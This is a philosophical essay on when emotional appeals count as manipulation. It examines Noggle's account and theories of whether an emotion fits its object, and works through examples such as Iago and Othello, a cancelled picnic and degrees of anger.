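# Fitting emotions and the line between legitimate and manipulative emotional appeals

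## How some theories of manipulation judge emotional appeals

An emotional appeal is an attempt to influence someone by arousing, strengthening or dampening an emotion. Charities, politicians, advertisers and people who want their partner to forgive them all make such appeals. Philosophers usually define manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion, which works by giving the target reasons, and coercion, which works by threats. Emotional appeals are hard to classify this way because many contain no threat and little argument, yet a good number of these do not look manipulative at all.

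On one group of theories, an emotional appeal is legitimate if the persuader tries to arouse a fitting emotion and manipulative if the emotion is unfitting. An emotion is fitting when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. "Legitimate" here means only "not manipulative", so a legitimate appeal may still be pushy or cruel. These theories are fairly new. Philosophers began to publish on the meaning of manipulation only in the 1970s, as Cohen notes in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), and the version of the theories that most of them now discuss dates from 1996.

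Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the source of that version, gives two examples that the theories have to explain. In one, a speaker reminds a listener of starving children in Rwanda and vividly describes their plight, so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. In the other, Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, plays on Othello's jealousy and anger until Othello, falsely believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful, murders her. Both persuaders dwell on chosen details and stir up a painful feeling, and both rely on that feeling to influence the listener in a way that a bare report might not. Noggle nonetheless takes it as obvious that Iago manipulates and the first speaker does not.

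The obvious difference is that Iago deceives Othello, but deception cannot be the general dividing line, because people also manipulate each other's feelings without it. An adult who sulks to get their way may tell no lies, and the friend who gives in knows the sulker is upset. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, adds the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion while a voice hinted that Barry Goldwater would start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a model case of manipulation, though Noggle finds nothing deceptive in its appeal to fear. That example is debatable, since a hint can mislead as well as a lie can, so the sulking case is a clearer example. It also counts against the idea that manipulation must be hidden, since the friend can see what is going on.

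### Why "bypassing reason" does not separate the two cases

Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) described the then-dominant view that manipulation occurs only if the persuader intentionally bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. This view is appealing because it explains why manipulation is the opposite of rational persuasion. Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains the problem with it.

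If "bypassing" reason means that reason plays no part at all, then only things like hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as it is popularly imagined, qualify. Iago's manipulation of Othello doesn't, because Othello reasons a great deal, though badly, from a misplaced handkerchief. Defenders of the view therefore have to define the word more broadly, so that a persuader bypasses reason by using any influence other than giving reasons. Emotional appeals present a dilemma for this broader definition.

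If every appeal to feeling bypasses reason, then the speaker who describes the starving children is a manipulator, as Iago is. So is a health agency that shows smokers graphic pictures of smoking's effects when they already know the facts, and so is anyone who invokes the Golden Rule by asking "how would you feel if someone did that to you?" Even if we accepted this and added that manipulation is often harmless, we would still need to distinguish harmless emotional manipulation from the wrongful kind.

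There are good reasons, though, to think that feeling can be part of reasoning well. Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, discusses the principle that persuasion should convince people on grounds that help to justify their leaning toward what the speaker proposes. Anyone who accepts this principle but does not want to condemn all emotional persuasion has to hold that an emotion can sometimes help to supply such grounds. If it can, the charity speaker need not be bypassing reason. But this does not answer the original question of which appeals are good.

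A defender might drop "bypass" and rely on "subvert", arguing that Iago corrupts Othello's judgement while the charity speaker does not corrupt the listener's. This seems to be the right direction, but the defender still needs a standard for when an emotion is in good or bad order. Without one, they cannot say that jealousy subverted Othello's thinking while sadness improved the listener's.

### Three levers and their ideal settings

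Noggle's proposal supplies such standards. On this view, a manipulator leads someone astray, as if by adjusting their "psychological levers". Noggle suggests that there are three levers, for belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting that people try to reach in their own case, and to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal. Since almost nobody's levers start at the ideal, Noggle adds in a footnote that, strictly, the manipulator tries to move them further from it.

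The ideal for belief is that a person's beliefs are true and that, when making a decision, the person attends to all and only the true beliefs relevant to it. Lying undermines the first part of this ideal, and burying a listener in accurate but irrelevant detail undermines the second. The ideal for desire is that people most want to do what they themselves judge they have most reason to do. A tempter works against this by trying to make a person want something more strongly than the person's own judgement supports. Conditioning can also work against it. Noggle retells the story that the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention only when he took a step toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, the students made Skinner want to move without giving him any reason to.

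The first of the two ideals for emotion is appropriateness, or fit. As a rough rule, Noggle says that when a person wants something to be the case, joy and hope are appropriate if they believe that it is or probably is, and fear and anger are appropriate if they believe that it is not or probably is not. The belief should also be true. Othello's jealousy would be appropriate if Desdemona were unfaithful, but she is not.

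The rule is too coarse to settle which negative emotion fits. Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness or regret is called for. Noggle thinks Paul manipulates Peter. One might reply that Peter cannot become angry without coming to believe that Mary has let him down, in which case Paul's offence is ordinary deception. That reply assumes that anger requires such a belief, so people who think someone can feel anger while knowing that nobody is to blame will not accept it.

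The second ideal concerns salience, which is how strongly something stands out to a person making a decision. Noggle takes the idea from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who held that emotions help determine what people notice, which questions they pursue and which options they consider. Fear, for example, makes a person pay attention to the approaching tornado. When emotions guide attention well, what stands out most is what matters most in the situation.

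Two examples show how a persuader can exploit an emotion. In the first, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing the restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. He is trying to use her sympathy to make his preference count for more than it should that night. He isn't trying to inform her, since she already knows what he would like to eat. In the second, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit over the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack brings up the layoffs because she will be easier to bully into visiting his family if she is anxious.

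In the second case, Jill's anxiety may fit its object, because her job may really be at risk. Jack goes wrong by using that anxiety to influence her decision about the holidays, on which it has no bearing. So on the full 1996 account, a persuader can manipulate someone with a fitting emotion by using it to make something stand out more than its relevance warrants. A test that checks only whether the emotion fits its object would miss this.

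### Direction and intention

On this account, no technique is manipulative in itself. According to Noggle, a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement is doing therapy, though the method resembles what Skinner's students did. The speaker who describes the starving children uses vivid detail to move an emotion toward its ideal, while Iago uses it to move an emotion away from its ideal.

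Whether an appeal is manipulative depends on the direction in which the persuader means to move the target, even if the attempt fails. Noggle models this on lying, since a person can lie without fooling anybody. Noggle judges the direction against the ideal that the persuader thinks right for the target, a choice that some other philosophers reject. Manipulation may therefore be hard for an observer to detect. If Smith makes Jones very angry, the observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. If Smith thinks Jones is taking a serious wrong too lightly, words that would otherwise be manipulative may be an honest attempt to get Jones to see how bad it was.

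In a later paper, *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, Noggle offers a plainer test. A manipulator tries to degrade the target's decision-making situation, while someone using sincere nonrational persuasion tries to improve it, for instance by helping the target appreciate emotionally what they already know. Cohen rejects the theory overall but calls this formulation uniquely useful for judging influence other than argument.

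However, the two tests may not always agree. Suppose a persuader temporarily induces a bad state of mind because that is the only way to get the target to a good one. In 1996 Noggle called this manipulation, though of a kind that might sometimes be permissible. On the later wording alone, one could say that the persuader is not manipulating, because they are trying to improve the target's situation. Noggle probably did not intend that reading, since the same passage equates degrading someone's situation with tricking them into a faulty mental state. On that understanding, the two tests are nearly equivalent.

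Theories of this kind are norm-deviation accounts, which hold that manipulation involves making a belief, desire or emotion fall short of the standard that governs it. The best known is Noggle's, called the trickery account. In 2025 Noggle folded it into a broader "Mistake Account", which also covers pressure such as nagging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several related accounts. Anne Barnhill adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, against their own interest. Keith Dowding, who writes about persuasion in a democracy, would bar speakers from appealing to emotions they do not share. His rule is stricter than Noggle's condition in at least one respect. A relief worker left numb by years of famine could not appeal to a donor's sadness under Dowding's rule, but could under Noggle's, as long as the worker still thought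 sadness was the right response.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls the trickery account the most influential theory of manipulation but argues that it is wrong. The debate continues. De Marco and Davies (2026), in *Manipulation*, announced that Noggle and Cohen would each present a view and respond to the other's in the September 2026 issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, and that four more philosophers would comment in March 2027.

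### The fittingness test as an argument

If one leaves beliefs and desires aside, and for the moment salience too, the reasoning behind the fittingness test runs like this:

1. An emotion can fit its object or fail to fit it.
2. Someone with an unfitting emotion is in a faulty state of mind, much as someone with a false belief is, even if the emotion does them good.
3. To try to put someone into a faulty state of mind, or to make a faulty one worse, is to manipulate them.
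4. So an appeal is manipulative if the persuader aims at an unfitting emotion.
5. An emotional appeal is manipulative only if the persuader tries to make the target's emotions faulty, or more faulty than they were.
6. An emotion is faulty only if it fails to fit.
7. So an appeal is not manipulative if the persuader aims at a fitting emotion.

Premise 1 is more open to dispute than it seems. Noggle admits that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, and he doubts that an objective standard exists to settle the question.

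Premise 2 depends on the comparison with belief, and Noggle defends the two halves of that comparison differently. Noggle's defense of the first half is that anyone who reasons at all aims at true beliefs. The defense of the second is that emotions attach people to whom and what they care about, and so make them the kind of moral agents that human beings are. This is a reason to want people to have emotions, and some reason to want those emotions to be fitting. But a person might be content with cheerfulness that the facts do not warrant, while nobody could be content with a belief they noticed was false.

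The word "try" makes premise 3 difficult. Klenk asks whether the manipulator has to aim at a faulty state of mind as such, or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. Paul wants Peter to be angry with Mary, and presumably would not mind if she turned out to deserve it. The premise therefore applies to Paul only if it is enough that he tries to make Peter angry while believing that the anger does not fit.

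Jill's case threatens premise 6, since her anxiety is fitting and Jack still puts it to bad use. A defender can either drop the premise and say that an emotion can also be faulty in its salience, as Noggle in effect did, or broaden the notion of fit to include an emotion's bearing on the decision at hand. The second option keeps the test simple, but "fit" then means more than that the object merits the emotion.

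Aiming at an unfitting emotion is sufficient to make an appeal manipulative, according to step 4, and step 7 adds that such an aim is necessary for manipulation by emotion. Noggle asserts both claims in a broader form that covers all three levers, holding that an action is manipulative if and only if the persuader intends to lead the target astray. The Othello case requires only step 4, but clearing the speaker who describes the starving children also requires step 7.

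Either claim could be true without the other. If only the first holds, aiming at an unfitting emotion is always manipulative, but a charity could arouse wholly fitting sadness and still manipulate its donors. If only the second holds, appealing to a fitting emotion is never manipulative, and appealing to an unfitting one is manipulative only if something else is also wrong with the appeal. Klenk offers counterexamples to the second claim, that manipulation requires an unfitting emotion, while Cohen rejects both claims.

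## What it means for an emotion to fit

An emotion is fitting when its object merits it. Many English words express this relation, such as "shameful" for an act that merits shame and "admirable" for a person who merits admiration. Meriting an emotion is different from causing it. Harmless spiders frighten many people without meriting fear, and a joke can be funny even if the audience is too tired to laugh.

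Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, explains the distinction philosophers draw between an emotion's particular object and its "formal object". The particular object is what a given episode of the emotion is about. For fear, it might be a snake, a clown, a job interview or global warming. The formal object is the property supposedly shared by everything that type of emotion is about, which for fear is danger. On most views, fear of a snake fits if the snake is dangerous.

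The table gives common conditions for six emotions that persuaders often try to arouse.

| Emotion | What its object must be like | A case where it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | A danger or threat | A friendly dog |
| Anger | An offence or wrong that someone has committed | A storm that ruins a holiday |
| Guilt | A wrong for which the person feeling guilty is to blame | An accident that a careful driver could not have prevented |
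| Pity | Another's suffering or misfortune | A stranger who is only pretending to be ill |
| Pride | Something good that reflects well on the person feeling proud | A medal won by someone with no connection to that person |
| Envy | A rival's having something good that the envious person lacks | A colleague's pay rise that turns out to be a rumour |

Philosophers dispute several of these rows. Olson (2023) reviews *Rational Sentimentalism*, a book by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who have probably done more than anyone else to shape the debate about fit. They think that guilt can fit without any moral wrong. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can succeed. D'Arms and Jacobson argue that even if he acted as he morally ought to, he betrayed her, and guilt fits a personal betrayal. Olson replies that any personal betrayal may be wrong in one respect, even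 when other considerations outweigh that wrong. Their disagreement affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a doctor breaks a promise to her son in order to treat an emergency, and the son tries to make her feel guilty. If guilt requires wrongdoing and she did nothing wrong, the guilt he wants her to feel is unfitting, but if betrayal is enough, it may fit.

Philosophers even disagree about whether envy ever fits. In *The Things We Envy*, Protasi contrasts Kant, who thought it never does, with D'Arms and Jacobson, who defend it as a response to people's concern with their position relative to others. If Kant is right, every advertisement that appeals to envy is designed to evoke an unfitting emotion.

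D'Arms and Jacobson also distinguish an emotion's shape from its size. Envy has the wrong shape if the rival has nothing worth wanting, and the wrong size if it is all-consuming when the rival has something only slightly better. The table covers only shape, and size raises further problems.

### Fitting emotions that are unwise or wrong to feel

People call an emotion inappropriate for many reasons, and often they don't mean that it fails to fit. Pál-Wallin gives two examples. In the first, a hiker meets a growling bear that is about to attack. Fear fits, but if it makes escape less likely, the hiker would be better off without it. In the second, a traveller's partner has promised to meet them at the airport but forgets and goes drinking with friends. Anger fits, because the partner broke the promise. But if the partner takes letting people down so badly that the traveller's anger would leave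 the partner in agony for a month, it may be wrong to be angry.

The hiker's reason for staying calm and the traveller's reason for letting the matter go are each a "reason of the wrong kind". Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, explains the idea with an evil demon who threatens to torture someone unless they admire him. The threat gives that person an excellent reason to admire the demon if they can, but it doesn't make him admirable. Sara's kindness is a reason of the right kind for admiring her, because it counts toward her being admirable. Some philosophers deny that the demon's threat is a reason to admire him at all and say it is only a reason to want to admire him, but on either view the threat has no bearing on whether admiration fits.

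D'Arms and Jacobson argued in 2000 that moral philosophers often commit the "moralistic fallacy", inferring that an emotion does not fit from the claim that it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. Their best-known example is a racist or sexist joke. It may be wrong to be amused by the joke, but it doesn't follow that the joke isn't funny. Similarly, a widowed parent may have a duty to hold back grief for the children's sake, but the death is no less sad.

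*The good fit* (Yao, 2023) separates two errors that the fallacy can involve. One is to think that the wrongness of laughing at a joke makes it unfunny, which is like thinking that a belief is false because it is wicked to hold it. The other is to offer that wrongness as evidence that the joke isn't funny.

If D'Arms and Jacobson are right that an emotion can fit even when it is wrong to feel it, some objectionable appeals pass the fittingness test. A comedian who gets a crowd to laugh at a racist joke that really is funny has aroused a fitting emotion. By the test, the comedian has not manipulated anyone, whatever else is wrong with telling the joke. A good cause also doesn't make an emotion fit. If a charity invents a starving child to raise money for real ones, the pity it asks for has no real object and so does not fit.

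### Yao's reply on behalf of moral criticism

Yao agrees that both are errors, but thinks philosophers make them much less often than D'Arms and Jacobson suppose. Yao grants that the charge of error works against someone who argues that an emotion doesn't fit because it would have bad effects or because feeling it would break a moral rule. The charge works less well against criticism of the character an emotion reveals.

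The main example is courage. D'Arms and Jacobson describe a brave warrior in a battle that must not be lost. They think it best to say that he is unafraid even though the situation is fearsome, so what a virtuous person feels can differ from what it is fitting to feel. Yao answers that Aristotle understood courage differently. Aristotle thought that death in such a battle would be less fearsome because it would be noble, and the brave man's feelings are accurate because they respond to this. A soldier who feels no fear because he thinks nothing can hurt him does not count as brave. Since Aristotelians take accurate emotions to be part of virtue, they can infer that an emotion fits from the fact that a virtuous person would feel it, without claiming that virtue makes it fit. Similarly, an ideal believer's beliefs would be true, but not because the ideal believer held them.

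This shows that the Aristotelian makes no logical error, but the inference may not be much use in practice, because it helps only if one can tell what a virtuous person would feel without first working out which emotion fits.

Yao discusses a story by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch in which a woman called M finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and noisy. M reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Snobbery and jealousy distort how people see others, so M's faults are evidence that her contempt doesn't fit, just as a witness's poor eyesight is evidence against what the witness reports. The target of an emotional appeal can reason as M does. If Othello had known that he was prone to jealousy, he would have had some grounds for distrusting the jealousy that Iago encouraged.

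Yao also claims more broadly that nobody can work out in a morally neutral way when emotions fit. Compassion, which is close to pity, is a good test of this claim. D'Arms and Jacobson hold that compassion does not fit suffering that people deserve because their own wrongdoing caused it. Robert Roberts, another philosopher of emotion, holds that all suffering merits compassion. D'Arms and Jacobson suggest that Roberts has confused a Christian ideal of how to feel with a condition of fit. Yao thinks it fairer to read a view like Roberts's as a claim about what people in distress merit.

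Suppose a prison charity describes the loneliness of convicted murderers to raise money. The compassion it hopes for may not fit on D'Arms and Jacobson's condition, but it does on Roberts's. Choosing between these conditions appears to require deciding what wrongdoers deserve, so Yao seems right about compassion. Yao says the same of fear, since calling injury and death dangers assumes that safety and life are good. That is true, but few people would dispute the assumption, so it should cause less trouble in practice. Yao's reply does not support the claim that the racist joke is unfunny because laughing at it would hurt people.

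### Fitting the facts and fitting the evidence

A prankster who has no wish to hurt anyone points a replica gun at a shop assistant, and the replica looks exactly like a real gun. The assistant's fear is objectively unfitting because there is no danger, but it is subjectively fitting because all the assistant's evidence points to danger. If the gun were real but the assistant had every reason to think it was a toy, fear would be objectively fitting but subjectively unfitting.

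Naar makes the same contrast with admiration in *The Fittingness of Emotions*. Admiring someone on overwhelming but misleading evidence makes sense from the admirer's own perspective, while someone who admires a truly admirable person without any evidence of their merits is merely lucky.

"Subjective fit" can mean fit with a person's beliefs or fit with their evidence, and these can differ because people don't always believe what their evidence supports. If a shop assistant is convinced, for no good reason, that every customer's phone is a gun, their fear fits their beliefs but not their evidence.

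A test for manipulation cannot rely on subjective fit alone. The prankster would pass it by giving the assistant excellent evidence of danger, and Iago could pass it by forging better evidence against Desdemona. Objective fit alone is also unsatisfactory. A neighbour who sincerely passes on a false flood warning arouses fear where there is no danger, but hardly anyone would call that manipulative. Noggle gets both cases right by asking whether the emotion fits the facts as the persuader sees them, since the prankster knows there is no danger and the neighbour thinks there is.

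### What fit consists in

People who agree about all of these cases can still disagree about what fit is. The simplest account compares it to truth. A belief is true if the world is as the belief represents it. Similarly, Christine Tappolet argues that fear of a dog represents the dog as dangerous and fits if the dog is dangerous. She concludes that fit is plausibly "nothing but representational correctness" (quoted in Lewis 2024, *Emotion, Value, and the Normativity of Fittingness*). In *Which Attitudes for the Fitting Attitude Analysis of Value?*, Deonna and Teroni also understand fit as correctness, and they separate it from whether a person has good grounds for the emotion. But they think fear is an attitude that evaluates the dog, and that danger is not part of what fear represents.

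If fit is correctness, judging an emotional appeal is much like judging a statement. One asks how the emotion would represent its object and whether the object is that way. This suits Noggle, who models manipulation on lying. The account is harder to apply to appeals that dampen an emotion. Suppose a man has cheated a friend, and an accomplice jokes with him until he stops feeling guilty, without telling him anything false. Once his guilt is gone, it can't misrepresent anything. A defender of the account would have to add that people sometimes ought to feel a particular emotion, and that seems to go beyond correctness.

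Naar argues that fit is not just correctness but a normative relation, in which something about the object counts in favour of the emotion. A person's achievements count in favour of admiring that person. The mere truth of a proposition does not in the same way count in favour of believing it, since that takes evidence. Naar also thinks that an unfitting emotion involves a mistake beyond getting the object wrong. Someone who wants a saucer of mud has misjudged its value, but they could have misjudged it without wanting it, so wanting it is a further mistake. Actions can be appropriate too. An offensive remark might make retaliation appropriate in the same way it makes anger appropriate, although retaliating is not a way of representing the remark.

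Another of Naar's arguments is less convincing. Naar points out that people can sensibly call an emotion subjectively appropriate, whereas it makes no clear sense to call a false belief subjectively true. If fit were like truth, we would not expect this difference. But a defender of correctness can reply that in ordinary speech "appropriate" can mean either correct or justified. The shop assistant's fear is incorrect but justified, just as the assistant's belief that the gun is real is false but justified.

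Lewis adds that fit sometimes permits an emotion and sometimes requires it. Nobody is to blame for failing to admire Michael Jordan, but someone who feels no gratitude after receiving a kidney from a generous stranger is open to blame unless they have an excuse. Correctness alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Berker (2022) also thinks that fit is normative, but argues in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting* that the fitting is a category of its own, separate both from goodness and badness and from what people must or may do.

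Lewis's version does account well for the man who cheated his friend. He ought to feel guilty, so the accomplice who joked him out of his guilt made him fail to feel as he should. A critic who talks a fan out of admiring Jordan doesn't cause that kind of failure.

Emotions motivate people as well as representing things. Fear drives people toward safety, and guilt drives them toward making amends. On Mason's hybrid account, an emotion fits if it represents its object accurately and if reasons of the right kind support its motivation. Mason describes Beatrice, whose guilt accurately represents what she did as a grave offence but gives her only a weak urge to make amends. Something seems to be wrong with her guilt, even though it is accurate.

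D'Arms has suggested that defenders of correctness could say the strength of the urge is part of how the emotion represents its object. Beatrice's guilt would then misrepresent her offence as minor. Mason replies that resentment often weakens over ten years while the person still sees clearly how serious the offence was. This seems right about resentment, and it makes it hard to infer what someone's emotion represents from how strongly it moves them.

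Suppose Beatrice's lawyer soothes away what remains of her wish to apologise, because an apology might be expensive, but doesn't change her view of the offence. If fit is only correctness, her guilt fits as well as before. On Mason's account it fits even worse, so the lawyer may be manipulating her.

Pál-Wallin rejects the comparison with truth. On this account, people express what they care about through their emotions, so whether an emotion fits depends partly on facts about the person who has it. Pál-Wallin writes that a hiker's fear of a bear fits if the bear is about to attack and the hiker still wants to live. The account works especially well for sentimental value. A chipped mug may merit affection only from the person whose grandmother used it.

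If whether an emotion fits depends on what a person cares about, a persuader would need to know what the target cares about to know which emotions would fit. News that the village church is closing could merit sadness from someone who worshipped there but not from a neighbour who never cared about it. But a persuader also seems able to make an emotion fit by changing what the target cares about. An advertiser might first get people to care about owning the newest phone, and then arouse a fitting dissatisfaction with their old one. Anyone who thinks the advertiser manipulates them would have to say that the manipulation lies in how they came to care.

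There probably also has to be a limit on which concerns count. Otherwise, a bigot's fear of new neighbours would fit simply because the bigot cares about keeping outsiders away. D'Arms and Jacobson, who appeal to concerns that people generally share, face a similar problem. They argue that anger is sometimes fitting because the concern behind it is deep and wide. A concern is deep if people could not get rid of it without great sacrifice, if at all, and wide if it shows up in many of their other commitments. Olson observes that hostility to outsiders might also be deep and wide. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it couldn't undermine anger too, and concludes that they leave it unclear how anyone can know which emotions fit.

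### The cancelled picnic, step by step

All of these accounts give the same result in many everyday cases. In one such case, from Noggle, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul tries to make Peter angry with her because he wants Peter to dislike her. One can judge in five steps whether Peter's anger would fit.

1. Identify the emotion. Paul wants Peter to be angry. Anger and disappointment can sound alike, so it helps to ask what the emotion would move Peter to do. Anger would move him to reproach Mary, and disappointment probably wouldn't.
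2. Identify its object. Peter would be angry with Mary for cancelling. The loss of the picnic is a different object, and it is what he might feel sad about.
3. State the condition. Anger fits if Mary has wronged Peter. Regret fits if something that Peter wanted has fallen through.
4. Check the facts. Mary had no choice, so she has not wronged him. If Paul hid this from Peter, the anger might fit Peter's evidence, but it still wouldn't fit the facts.
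5. Check what Peter cares about. He was presumably looking forward to the picnic, so regret fits. If he had been dreading it, relief might fit better.

So anger doesn't fit, but regret does. The steps don't include Paul's reason for wanting Peter to be angry. That reason explains why the anger would be convenient for Paul, but it doesn't affect whether Mary merits it.

If Mary had cancelled because she got a better invitation, the result of step 4 would change and some anger would fit. Paul might then only be pointing out a slight that Peter had missed, even if Paul enjoyed doing it.

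Step 2 is easy to get wrong, and a persuader can exploit that. Suppose Paul says "she always does this", and Mary really has cancelled five times before for no good reason. Anger at her record may well fit, but anger at her for today's cancellation still doesn't, because today she had no choice. If Paul offers her record as grounds for anger and lets Peter direct the anger at today's cancellation, he can arouse an unfitting emotion while saying only true things.

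## When a fitting emotion is too strong or too weak

If Mary cancelled the picnic because she got a better invitation, some anger fits. But if Peter is so furious that he resolves never to speak to her again, he is probably angrier than the slight merits. If so, his anger fails what Mason calls the proportionality condition, under which an emotion fits only if its object merits that emotion as strongly as it is felt. Strong admiration for someone who is only a little admirable also fails the condition, as does feeling too little shame about a very shameful act.

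Mason's discussion of guilt suggests what determines how much of an emotion is merited. Suppose a woman breaks an important promise to do a small amount of good. The broken promise counts toward her act being an offence, and the good counts against it. If the promise outweighs the good, she is guilty of an offence, and how far it outweighs the good determines how serious the offence is and how much guilt it merits. A persuader might make her feel guiltier than that without lying, by repeatedly talking about the promise and never mentioning the good.

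### Smith and Jones in numbers

In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones very angry. Invented numbers make the example easier to work through. Suppose a colleague has taken credit for Jones's work, and Smith thinks this merits anger of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table lists six things Smith might try to do.

| Jones's anger now | Anger Smith aims at | Distance from 4, before and after | Is Smith trying to make the anger less fitting? |
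|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2, then 0 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 2, then 3 | Yes |
| 9 | 6 | 5, then 2 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0, then 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 2, then 1 | Debatable |
| 9 | 1 | 5, then 3 | Debatable |

Smith might use much the same words to raise Jones's anger from 2 to 4 as to raise it from 2 to 7, but he intends to stop at a different level. If manipulation were simply trying to produce an unfitting emotion, Smith would be manipulating Jones even when calming him from 9 to 6, because Jones would still be angrier than Smith thinks he should be. Noggle avoids this result in a footnote, where he says that a manipulator tries to make someone fall further short of the ideal than they already do.

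The last two rows are harder. If only distance from the fitting strength matters, Smith improves Jones's anger by taking it from 9 to 1. But if Smith is the colleague's friend and wants Jones to forget the whole thing, he is trying to make Jones take a real wrong too lightly. That looks manipulative even though Jones started out much too angry. A defender of the test could treat excess and deficiency as separate faults, so that Smith replaces one fault with another. On this stricter reading, Smith manipulates Jones whenever he deliberately aims past the strength he thinks right, so deliberately taking Jones from 2 to 5 is manipulative too.

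The stricter reading seems harsh if Smith can't control Jones's anger precisely and must either leave it at 2 or overshoot slightly. Still, it is probably better, because in most cases Smith could aim at 4 and chooses not to. It also doesn't require measuring distances. One needs to know only whether the anger Smith aims at is above or below what he thinks the offence merits, and whether Jones's anger began above or below that level.

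The words "than they already do" cause another problem. Suppose Jones's anger is at 7 and would soon cool to 4, but Smith keeps it at 7 by reminding him of the theft. Jones ends up no angrier than he was, so on a literal reading of Noggle's footnote, Smith's reminders don't count as manipulation. It would make more sense to compare Jones's anger with what he would have felt without the reminders.

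These numbers are all Smith's estimates, so if he thinks Jones is at 2 when Jones is already at 4, and therefore pushes him to 6, he has made a mistake but has not manipulated him.

### What the numbers measure

Even ranking emotions by strength is difficult, because strength has several aspects. Mason uses the word to mean whichever aspects of an emotion bear on its proportionality, and leaves open whether these include bodily feelings, such as a pounding heart. They do seem to include attention and motivation. In one of Mason's examples, Tony's fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, but he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. In another, Sophie commits a minor faux pas, keeps thinking about it, and says she can never show her face there again. A friend who tells her it wasn't that embarrassing is criticising her brooding and her plan to stay away at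 least as much as how bad she feels.

Helton, in *How Emotions Fade*, distinguishes how intense an emotion feels from how readily something triggers it. A persuader can exploit the difference. Suppose Smith calmly mentions the stolen credit at lunch every day for a month. Jones never feels more than mildly annoyed, but everything at work now reminds him of it, and he has begun keeping a list of the colleague's mistakes. His anger feels about as intense as it should, but it takes up far too much of his attention. Mason requires every relevant aspect of an emotion to be proportionate, so the mildness of Jones's anger can't make up for his brooding. This seems right, and it means that a persuader who keeps people calm may still have given them too strong an emotion.

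People also differ in how strongly they feel emotions. Anger that Jones finds moderate might be the strongest his placid sister has ever felt. Smith could ask whether the stolen credit bothers Jones more than worse wrongs do. But that comparison misses people who overreact to everything, since they may still react more strongly to worse wrongs. Behavior is a firmer standard, because screaming at a colleague over a small slight is excessive no matter who does it. It is still imperfect, since Jones may be seething but have excellent self-control.

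Some differences in how strongly people feel may not be errors. If fit depends on what the person cares about, as Pál-Wallin holds, the same theft of credit could merit more anger from someone whose career depends on recognition than from someone who retires next month.

### One merited strength or a range

Nobody judges anger precisely enough to say that an offence merits anger of exactly 4. Mason allows that a range of strengths may often be proportionate, so suppose the stolen credit merits anything from 3 to 5. The test is then more plausible, because Smith no longer counts as a manipulator for wanting Jones to be slightly angrier than a careful judge would be.

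A range of fitting strengths also gives persuaders some freedom. Suppose Jones's anger is at 4, and he will file a complaint if it reaches 5 but will otherwise let the matter drop. Smith wants the colleague punished and tries to raise Jones's anger to 5, while the colleague's friend tries to lower it to 3. Both aim at anger that fits, so neither manipulates him by this test, although their influence may decide whether he files the complaint. If 4 were the only fitting strength, both would be aiming at the wrong one.

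Smith might instead think that only one strength is right, without knowing where between 3 and 5 it lies. He would still pass, because he doesn't believe that 5 is too much. But if he picks 5 only because it suits him, he is a bit like someone who makes a claim without caring whether it is true.

### Old losses and old grievances

The strength of emotion that an event merits may also change over time. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) describes a puzzle about this. Marušić's mother died suddenly at 55, and the grief was intense, but within a few weeks Marušić could live more or less as before. Her death was the reason for the grief and has not changed, so it is hard to see why less grief should be the right response. Marušić thinks similar puzzles arise for anger, indignation and guilt.

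The obvious explanations don't fully solve the puzzle. Having a job to do or children to look after is the wrong kind of reason to grieve less, as a reward for cheering up would be. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out that the shock wears off and that a dead parent gradually becomes less central to one's life. Marušić accepts both points but replies that grief is mainly about the death, not its suddenness, and that love usually lasts much longer than grief.

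One could conclude that the reasons for grief never expire, and that people who recover are failing to respond to them. *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time* defends a similar sceptical view: emotions often fade for reasons that have nothing to do with fit, which leaves people with a kind of blindness. The view still allows people to appeal to practical reasons against staying angry or sad, so it is less severe than it sounds. Marušić rejects the idea that reasons never expire, using the philosopher Dan Moller's example of imaginary creatures who mourn a dead spouse as keenly after fifty years as after half an hour. These creatures seem stuck, and no more rational than human beings.

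But the difference seems to depend on whether someone has already grieved, since time alone can't explain it. Marušić imagines someone who survives a car crash that kills their mother and wakes from a coma ten years later. Hearing that the crash was ten years ago would be no relief to this person. Marušić concludes that reasons for grief do expire as people grieve, but that grievers who ask why will find only reasons of the wrong kind.

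Na'aman is more optimistic in *The Rationality of Emotional Change*. On this view, an emotion can be wrong in length as well as in shape and size, and some emotions are "rationally self-consuming", meaning that they become less fitting the longer they last. Someone who learns of a friend's death long afterwards may fittingly grieve later than those who heard at once. For Na'aman, having grieved is a background condition that affects how much grief the death still merits, rather than itself a reason to grieve less. Similarly, someone who marries a great artist may start to feel fitting pride in the artist's achievements, though the achievements have not changed.

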